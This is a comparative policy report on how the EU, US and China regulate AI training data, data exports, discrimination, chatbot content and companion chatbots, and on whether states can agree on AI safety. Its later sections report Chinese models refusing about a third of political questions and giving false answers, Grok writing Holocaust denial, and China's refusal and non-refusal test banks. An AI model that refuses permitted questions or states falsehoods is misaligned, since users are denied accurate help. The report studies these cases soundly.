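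The developer's duties may continue after training, because a model can retain personal data in its weights. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of getting it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If the chatbot failed this test, the GDPR would still apply to it, and a hospital that bought it would have to check whether the developer had trained it lawfully. If the developer had trained the model unlawfully but then anonymised it to this standard, the GDPR would not apply to its later use.

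The forum needs a separate justification to send the European data abroad. The simplest is an adequacy decision, an EU finding that another country protects personal data well enough for it to be sent there freely. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined a transatlantic privacy framework. Otherwise the forum can use standard contract clauses, but it has to check that the destination country's law doesn't defeat them.

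China has no EU adequacy decision, so companies must show that Europeans' data is properly protected when it is accessed from there, which is difficult. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown this for data accessed by staff in China. Based on figures in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), that fine was almost half the value of all GDPR fines recorded in 2025.

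#### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and add an article, 88c, confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI training. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed the narrower definition and saw no need for the new article, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

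In April 2026, national governments explicitly rejected the new article on AI training in their draft, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. But on 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position that restores the article under a new number. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* adds that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and would allow some use of sensitive data for training, with safeguards.

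Sources disagree about how much this would change. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, describes the draft from earlier that month more cautiously, as letting companies rely on legitimate interest if they meet certain standards. The disagreement is about the third step of the test. If noyb is right, a developer would no longer have to show that its interests outweigh those of the people in the data. If noyb is wrong, the article mostly confirms what the EDPB already allowed in 2024. Users would have a right to object in either case, though noyb points out that they already have one.

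A less prominent change might help the forum more. The October draft let pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, count as non-personal when held by certain recipients. The forum could keep the list that matches codes to names and sell the coded data. That probably wouldn't work for months of location history, because a phone that is at the same address every night more or less identifies its owner.

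None of this is law yet. The European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Its members have filed over 1,500 amendments. Ströbele Romero reports that one of its two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, rules out compromises on data protection, while the other, the conservative Aura Salla, wants real deregulation.

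### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, only federal laws that cover particular sectors. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. It protects a diabetes diagnosis in a doctor's file but not in a patient's forum post.

States have filled some of the gap. Supporters of a federal bill count 22 states with privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). These laws generally exempt publicly available information, so the developer could use most of the American users' names and public posts without permission.

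The location history is harder to use. Many of the state laws require consent before a company processes someone's precise location, and Maryland bans selling it altogether. In a state without a privacy law, the forum could probably sell the locations unless it had promised users it wouldn't. If it had, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, could pursue it for deception. The developer's right to use someone's location history can therefore depend on which state that person lives in.

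A Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, would replace this patchwork with one national standard. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that backers presented it at a June hearing as an American alternative to Europe's rules. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible, said, "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate." Critics at the hearing said the bill would weaken stronger state laws. By September, Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) had counted 49 federal privacy bills, none of which had become a general privacy law.

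#### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

The strictest federal limit on the dataset is a national security rule. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies they control. The rule applies when the data transferred within a year exceeds a threshold, such as precise locations from 1,000 devices or health data on 10,000 people.

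The forum has 50,000 American users, far above the limit for location data, so it can't sell their locations to a Chinese developer. Removing names or getting users' consent would not help, because the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data and has no exception for consent. The rule doesn't cover the forum's public posts, because a Chinese company could already read them on the open web.

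This rule would allow the forum to sell the locations to a German developer if the contract banned resale to the listed countries. The forum could also hire a Chinese contractor to work on its systems if it followed federal security requirements designed to keep the contractor away from usable data.

The Justice Department's rule also addresses AI models. In one example, selling access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health data in its training set can count as selling that data. This is close to the EDPB's view that a model may still contain personal data, although European regulators are mainly concerned about the patients whose records are exposed, while the Justice Department is concerned about who receives them.

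### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. It resembles the GDPR in many ways. People can see, correct and delete their data, and a company can be fined up to 5% of its annual turnover. But legitimate interest isn't one of its legal grounds for using data. The developer would need consent for the location history, and that consent would have to be separate from the general terms of service because the law treats data about movements and health as sensitive.

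Chinese law lets companies use information that people have made public themselves, within a "reasonable" scope and unless they object. A use that could seriously affect someone's interests still needs consent. It's unclear whether training a commercial chatbot on people's public posts about their health is reasonable, so a cautious developer would ask for consent. On paper, a Chinese developer therefore has less freedom than a European one.

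The law protects people mainly from companies. It applies to government bodies too, but they can use personal data without consent to carry out their legal duties, and security agencies have broad powers to demand that data.

A second statute, the Data Security Law, took effect in September 2021. It ranks data by its importance to the state rather than by its sensitivity for the person. "Important data" is information that could harm national security, the economy or public health if leaked. It can include data that isn't about individuals, such as detailed maps or industrial statistics.

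Both laws affect exports. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China relaxed in March 2024, the route depends mostly on how many people's data a company sends abroad in a calendar year:

| Data exported | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three formal routes |
| Ordinary personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification by an approved body |
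| Ordinary personal data on 1 million people or more, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | A government security assessment |
| Any amount of important data | A government security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules, and some routine transfers, such as those needed to book a foreign hotel, are exempt. Detailed rules for the certification route took effect only in January 2026.

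The forum has sensitive data on 50,000 Chinese users, so it needs a security assessment. It can't avoid this by sending the data in batches, because the users are counted cumulatively over the year. If it deleted the health posts and locations, it could legally export the remaining 50,000 names without using any of the three routes, but the names would be useless for training a medical chatbot.

### Enforcement against AI developers

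Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, was the first to act. On 30 March 2023 it issued an emergency order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data, ten days after a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI then suspended ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante lifted the ban on 11 April on condition that the company made changes, and within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

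The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported. The Garante also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

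A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, and published its reasons in May. The GDPR gives cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. But in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, Ireland recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main European base. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to the Irish regulator. As PPC Land explains, the court never considered whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully.

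This had been the only final GDPR decision on the launch of ChatGPT. After three years, several national investigations and a European taskforce, no penalty remained in force.

Italy's action against DeepSeek lasted longer. In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese developer to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company said it didn't operate in Italy and wasn't subject to European law. The ban was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum called it a notable exception to the lack of formal enforcement. In June 2025, Berlin's privacy regulator reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal because it sent users' data to China. Unlike OpenAI, which had benefited from opening an office in Dublin, DeepSeek had no European base and had to deal with each national regulator separately.

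Ireland's regulator has changed AI developers' practices without fining them. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta started training in May 2025, after adding clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the model's output. That month, a German court refused to block the training, accepting in urgent proceedings that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. In August 2024 the Irish regulator also took X to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

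In practice, the GDPR now lets Meta train AI on Europeans' public posts unless they object, which is fairly close to what companies can do in the United States. The fine print and the objection form are real protections, but most people will never fill in the form.

American regulators have few privacy laws to use against AI developers, yet one of their remedies is harsher than any of these European orders. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures, as well as the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC had accused the company of deceiving its users, so it did not need a general privacy law.

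China's best-known data penalty was a fine on Didi, a ride-hailing company rather than an AI developer. The Cyberspace Administration opened a national security review of Didi in July 2021, days after the company listed its shares in New York. A year later, the regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion), largely for collecting too much information about passengers and drivers. The stated violations were mostly about privacy, but the timing of the review suggests that officials were at least as worried about foreign access to the data.

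### Protecting people and guarding national data

Rules that protect individuals and rules that guard data for the state can block the same transfer, but different changes would make it legal. One test is whether the person's consent would be enough. Under the GDPR it can be, at least for occasional transfers, if the person knows the risks. Under the Justice Department's rule, consent makes no difference. In China, the forum needs its users' consent and the government's approval, because the export system serves both purposes.

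The forum's location data shows how the destination matters:

| Users' country | Sending it to the EU | Sending it to the United States | Sending it to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No export rule applies | Allowed if the recipient has joined the transatlantic framework, or under standard clauses | Standard clauses, plus a convincing case that Chinese law won't defeat them |
| United States | Sale allowed if the contract bans resale to listed countries; state privacy laws still apply | No export rule applies | Sale banned |
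| China | Government security assessment | Government security assessment | No export rule applies |

The EU's rules on data transfers depend on whether the destination country protects people's data. If China passed and enforced privacy laws that the EU considered equivalent to its own, including limits on state access, the EU's obstacle to transfers could disappear. The same reform would not take China off the US Justice Department's list, because that list depends on which governments Washington regards as adversaries.

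Policy writers often treat AI safety and data rules as one subject. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) compares China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and counts cross-border data flows as part of AI safety. It also notes that countries have no agreed definition of "privacy" or "security". That's a serious problem for any negotiation about data, since one side may be offering better privacy to a partner that wants to keep the data within its borders for security.

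### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

The gap between EU and US rules on training AI is narrowing, mostly because the EU is moving to loosen its rules. The Council's position would make it easier for European developers to train on personal data without consent. The spread of state laws has made US rules slightly stricter. China still relies mainly on consent, so a looser GDPR would widen the gap between the EU and China.

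US policy on data exports has moved closer to China's. The United States used to let companies send most personal data anywhere, but it now bans some sales for national security reasons. China relaxed its export rules in 2024 but kept the government assessment for large quantities of sensitive data. Even some European politicians now talk about personal data as an economic asset. According to Ströbele Romero, Salla would prefer European data to stay in Europe, but wants it included in trade talks with Washington so that American companies at least have to pay for it.

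Shared principles did little to prevent the earlier divergence in privacy law. Julie Brill, then a Microsoft vice president, pointed out in Science|Business' *EU/US divergence in data protection holds lessons for global regulation* (2023) that Europe and the United States had harmonised their privacy principles in 1980 and then went different ways. They had agreed that companies should collect personal data fairly and keep it secure. More than forty years later, the United States still has no general federal privacy law, and Europe has a strict one that regulators struggle to enforce.

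## How far apart are their ethics rules beneath the shared principles?

The EU, the United States and China all endorse fairness in AI, but their rules on discrimination and political content differ widely and sometimes conflict. Their rules on companion chatbots are more alike, even though nobody negotiated a common text.

### The shared principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, with American and European support. China isn't an OECD member, but a month later it endorsed the G20's AI principles, which draw on the OECD's. In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, including China, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The United States had left UNESCO by then. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

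UNESCO's Recommendation is more specific than the OECD's text in places. For instance, it states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China adopted the Recommendation while running one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, but because it isn't binding, China gave up very little by signing.

The best-known study of the apparent consensus is a 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. They searched for guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies, leaving out academic papers and laws, and ended up with 84 documents. They then coded the text by hand and grouped what they found into eleven principles. Five of these appeared in more than half of the documents:

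| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the things the documents meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explaining a decision; disclosing how a company uses data |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Removing bias; sharing AI's benefits; letting people challenge a decision |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Preventing injury; preventing discrimination; stopping hackers |
| Responsibility | 60 | Acting with integrity; settling who is legally liable |
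| Privacy | 47 | A value to uphold; a right to protect |

There is less agreement in the third column. Two organisations could both endorse "fairness" while one planned to clean its training data and the other to open an appeals office. Jobin and colleagues also found disagreement about why each principle matters, whom it applies to and how to carry it out. Some documents left open whether an AI system itself could be held responsible.

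The sample was skewed towards the West. RealKM's *Global convergence emerges around five ethical principles for AI* notes that the search probably favoured documents in English, and that the Beijing AI Principles, from leading Chinese institutes and companies, came out too late to include. The Beijing document appears to fit the same eleven principles, though, so adding it might not have changed the result much.

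Later, larger reviews didn't find a firmer consensus. Ienca and Vayena reviewed 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020), a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. No principle appeared in all of them, and the documents differed sharply on what to do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200 documents and found that most were non-binding and treated implementation superficially.

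### One principle, many rules

Laws are a better test of how far ethics rules differ than guidelines from companies and institutes, which take little effort to write. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) examines 11 rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States, and sorts their provisions by the OECD principle each one serves. China devoted over 30% of its requirements to fairness and human rights, a larger share than any of the others. The EU's largest share, over 40%, went to accountability.

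These percentages are based on counts of provisions, so a paragraph banning content that incites ethnic hatred counts the same as one giving someone a right to appeal. They therefore don't show that China cares most about human rights.

In a companion analysis, *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) counted how many requirements the governments shared. The seven jurisdictions used 74 different requirements 744 times. Only three appeared in all seven: data protection, non-discrimination, and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in just one or two jurisdictions.

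Non-discrimination is one of the three listed principles, but the rules on it still differ in kind. Some governments let people contest a discriminatory result, while others ban the discriminatory system. If a biased program rejects a woman for a job, the first kind of rule lets her challenge the rejection, and the second prohibits the employer from using the program at all.

### Discrimination

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. The developer trained it on the employer's past hires, who were mostly men, and it gives women lower scores.

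The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. The developer must examine the software's training data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce it. Under strict conditions, the developer may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias. The software must also let a human oversee and overrule it. These duties won't apply to hiring software until December 2027, but EU discrimination law already covers the employer's decision.

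China has no closely equivalent rules for hiring software. Its privacy law requires automated decisions to be fair and transparent, and lets people refuse a decision made solely by a machine if it seriously affects them. Its rules for public chatbots require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age, health and other traits when they choose training data and when the model answers.

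#### The "woke AI" order

American civil rights law also bans sex discrimination in hiring, whether a person or a program does it. But federal policy on AI models themselves has moved in nearly the opposite direction from Europe's. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025, describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

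The order lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers don't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

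These requirements are milder than the order's rhetoric. They apply only to federal purchases, and a vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) or similar documents. The order also overlaps somewhat with the EU's approach, since both discourage models that distort facts about race or sex. But the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that developers shouldn't build into models. A European engineer checking a hiring model for bias would have trouble doing so without similar concepts.

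The conflict could become more serious for private companies. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy under which training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might count as an unfair or deceptive business practice (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government can't make itself the judge of what is true.

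If the FTC enforced such a policy aggressively, a developer could face legal trouble in the US for work resembling what the EU requires. A direct conflict still seems avoidable. Deception normally depends on what a company tells its customers, so a developer that openly described its bias safeguards would have a decent defence. It could also release different versions of the model, at some cost.

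#### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 AI act would have required both developers and users of AI to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that companies challenged the act and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement less than three weeks later.

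The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly replaces prevention with notice. From 1 January 2027, the employer in the example would have to:

1. tell applicants that it uses the software
2. explain the software's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days
3. let her correct false personal data, though not the score itself
4. offer a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable"

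This gives the rejected woman a decent chance of finding out what happened, but it doesn't make the developer test the software for bias before selling it. If the data about her is accurate and the software scores women lower, her best hope under this law is the human reviewer. She can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the new act voids contract clauses that would make somebody else pay for a company's discriminatory use of AI. Companies therefore have a real incentive to be careful, but they become liable only after someone has been harmed.

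Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, according to *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the law.

The details of the rules are still in dispute. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules.

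Rules differ even between US states. California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment. If a recruiter properly reviews the software's ranking of applicants alongside other information and has the power to overrule it, California's rules don't apply, but Colorado's still do as long as the ranking affected the outcome.

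### Permitted content

China has the most detailed rules on what a chatbot may say. Its national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and builds on a technical document from 2024. The standard is formally voluntary, but providers use it for their compulsory security assessment.

The standard lists 31 risks in five categories:

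| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, use of someone's likeness |
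| Unsuitable for specialised uses | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine |

A provider then builds three banks of test questions. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two categories. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should *not* refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes.

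To pass, the model has to meet a threshold on a random sample from each bank:

- acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 questions from the main bank
- refusals of at least 95% of 300 questions from the second bank
- refusals of no more than 5% of 300 questions from the third

A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. Without the third test, a provider could pass the second by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. Officials want chatbots to discuss Chinese history, but in an approved way.

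The training data has to pass as well. Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Before using any source, the provider has to sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

European and American officials have nothing like this for political speech, and would reject most of the first category. But an engineer at a Western lab would find the method familiar, because labs also test whether models refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The sampling and scoring could stay the same if the questions were about nerve agents instead of separatism. The 2024 document told providers to watch for AI that copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but it set no question bank or pass rate for those dangers.

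AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) described the American order as mimicking China's state-driven approach. The comparison is partly right, since both governments want to influence a model's politics. But a company that ignores the American order loses federal contracts and can still sell to everyone else, while one that fails the Chinese assessment can't launch its chatbot to the public.

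The EU is between the two on content. It has no political test for chatbots, but its members ban some speech that the US Constitution protects. In November 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, prosecutors in Paris added Holocaust denial to an existing investigation of the platform X. The same statement would almost certainly be legal in the United States.

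The disagreement over sexual deepfakes is narrower. The EU has banned AI apps that make nude pictures of people without their consent, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. Minnesota also banned "nudify" tools, and xAI went to court to stop the ban. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the US Justice Department had sided with xAI. Yet publishing such pictures of a real person without consent has been a US federal crime since 2025. The EU and the US both regard the act as wrong, and the dispute is largely over whether governments may restrict the tool.

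### Companion chatbots and children

The best evidence for convergence in ethics rules comes from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California and Chinese regulators separately arrived at similar measures for them. Legislators began regulating these chatbots after parents blamed chatbots for the suicides of several American teenagers.

California's law on AI companions took effect in January 2026. China's internet regulator published its draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. The EU has no law specifically about AI companions, so the AI Act's general provisions apply.

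| | California | China's 2025 draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that the companion is AI | If a reasonable user could be misled, and always to users known to be minors | To all users | Unless it is obvious |
| Reminders to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors | After two hours of continuous use, for everyone | None |
| Talk of suicide | The operator must have a protocol and refer users to crisis services | A human takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | No specific duty |
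| Children | Measures to prevent sexually explicit images | A guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and a special mode for minors | A ban on exploiting age-related vulnerability in ways that cause significant harm |

Most of these measures would make sense to parents in both California and China. But the Chinese draft would also apply the country's political content rules to AI companions and make larger services undergo a security assessment. Its suicide rule would also be controversial in the United States, because it would require companies to identify a distressed user's family and call them. California relies more on courts, letting people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them.

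New York also requires reminders every three hours for all users, and Colorado's law on conversational AI will take effect in January 2027. Europe's strongest action so far came under a data rule, when Italy's privacy regulator fined the American company behind the companion Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective age check. That November, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent, but the resolution isn't binding.

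The rules on AI companions are converging, mainly on disclosure and protecting children, but they are still far from shared requirements because each regulator has chosen its own timing and remedy for the same worry. A company could probably build one product for California and New York by showing everyone a reminder every three hours. It could meet China's two-hour limit by changing a setting, but it would need staff to provide the human takeover China requires.

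### A treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is an attempt to turn ethics principles into binding international law. Parties must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must protect equality and privacy, assess risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium.

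Under the treaty, a party can either apply the principles and obligations directly to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three different choices. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations for these companies through the AI Act, Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, and Ukraine chose other measures. All three can therefore be parties to the same treaty and still have quite different rules for a private employer's hiring software.

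The treaty also has large exemptions. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems that aren't yet available for use.

Twenty countries and the EU have signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU isn't a member. China neither signed the treaty nor took part in the negotiations. The negotiators came from the 46 member countries, the EU and 11 other states, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*.

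The United States signed the treaty under President Biden, but ratification looks unlikely under an administration that objects to much of what Europeans mean by equality in AI. Even if enough other countries ratify it, the treaty would probably do more to connect governments that already agree on human rights than to bring in those that don't.

### Do the models themselves differ?

Rules on content matter more to this comparison because Chinese and American chatbots answer some questions differently. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from both countries. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. Some answers were also wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel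 Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

This doesn't prove that China's content rules caused the refusals. Chinese models also learn from a censored internet, so they may have seen little about Liu Xiaobo. But the gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive questions, as we would expect if the restrictions were deliberate. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than the model's country of origin, which suggests that training data isn't the whole explanation. The exact rates are probably out of date, because the study included models as old as GPT-3.5.

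Models differ in how they portray political figures as well as in what they refuse to answer. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the UN. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. The ratings differed between models from different regions and also among American models, particularly on progressive values. Nationality is therefore only a rough guide to a model's politics, because American companies' choices can make their models differ even under the same laws.

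The language of a prompt can also change the values in a single model's answers. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT and Ernie standard psychological questionnaires in English and Chinese. Both models' answers put more weight on relationships and context in Chinese than in English. GPT was also more likely to choose advertising slogans about family and community when asked in Chinese.

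Studies of how models answer political and cultural questions give safety testers a reason to specify the language of each test question. Two laboratories could run what they believed was the same test, one in English and one in Chinese, and get different results from the same model. However, these studies can't establish how a model handles a request for help with a pathogen.

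## Can states agree on safety without agreeing on values?

States can agree on safety without agreeing on values when they all regard the same outcome as a disaster and can recognise the danger from the same evidence. This applies to a model that helps someone make a pathogen, but not to one that writes political material a government calls destabilising, because governments disagree about whether such material is harmful.

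### The case for yes

The idea of agreeing without shared values comes from law. Two judges may both rule that a landlord must repair a staircase, one because tenants have rights and the other because repairs cost less than hospital bills. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1995) explains that such people agree on the result and a narrow reason for it, and leave out any larger theory. If they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

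*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) points out that people can also agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" and leave the details for later. Most governments have already done this with AI principles. An agreement on particulars is more useful for AI safety because it specifies what a company should do.

The philosopher John Rawls called a related idea an overlapping consensus: people with different religions or philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own outlook. This is more demanding than Sunstein's version, in which people can leave their deeper reasons unexamined, but it's probably more durable.

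ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, apply both ideas to cooperation between East Asia and the West. They think people often mistake misunderstandings for clashes of values. For example, Westerners tend to assume that China cares little about privacy, but in November 2019 a Chinese ministry banned 100 apps for failing privacy standards. They argue that countries can still share practical norms when their values do differ. They suggest starting by agreeing on outcomes to avoid, since people in every culture value safety and security.

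They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement reached without consensus on fundamental ethics, but this example is weak because no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is better evidence, because the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it while disagreeing about most other things.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to a dispute between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about far more capable AI in future. They recommend such agreements when a problem is urgent and nobody expects to resolve the underlying dispute soon. Both conditions also apply to governments, since Beijing and Washington won't settle their differences over free speech before the next AI models are released. But governments,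 unlike researchers, can impose export controls on each other, so success among researchers wouldn't prove much about states.

There is some evidence that governments already cooperate this way. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analysed 327 documents on AI from four international forums, including the African Union and the G20. The forums shared the same ten priorities but pursued them by different methods. However, those priorities included subjects like education, gender equality and the digital economy, not severe harm from advanced AI.

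Put together, the argument for yes runs like this:

1. Some outcomes are bad on the values of every government involved.
2. Governments can agree to prevent such an outcome without agreeing on why it is bad.
3. Officials can tell whether a model risks causing it without settling the values they disagree about.
4. Every government would rather have a shared rule against it than go without one.
5. Therefore, governments can share a rule against that outcome and keep their different values.

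### A model that helps make a pathogen

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide someone with modest laboratory training through making a virus that spreads between people. A European official might object to protect the right to life, an American official to protect national security, and a Chinese official to protect social stability from an epidemic. They can all object without discussing their reasons, because the virus could reach all of their countries.

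Governments have shown that they regard this outcome as bad. The United States, China and every EU member have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons outright. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiled statements from both countries and found that their experts share an understanding of some concrete dangers. More recently, the chair's statement at China's World AI Conference called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists and transnational criminals, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

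Officials can also identify the danger without debating values. Virologists can write questions about the hardest steps, put them to the model, and mark whether the answers would work in a laboratory. Chinese and German virologists should give roughly the same marks.

Each government would give up little under a shared rule, because it could block these answers for the public and still let vetted scientists use the model to develop vaccines. All four premises hold, at least for a model that is clearly this dangerous.

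### A model that spreads "destabilising" material

Suppose a user asks the same model for thousands of convincing posts urging people to join a peaceful protest against their government. A Chinese official might call this a safety failure, because China's rules require providers to prevent content that incites subversion. An American official would see constitutionally protected political speech. A European official might mainly want to know whether the accounts were labeled as automated.

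The argument's first premise is false because these officials don't agree that the outcome is bad. Some of them would see the remedy as the danger instead. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who lists AI that helps authoritarian regimes shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. On that view, training a chatbot to suppress criticism of the government creates a hazard.

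Officials in different states would also judge the same answer differently. According to the China Media Project, sample test questions that accompany China's content standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

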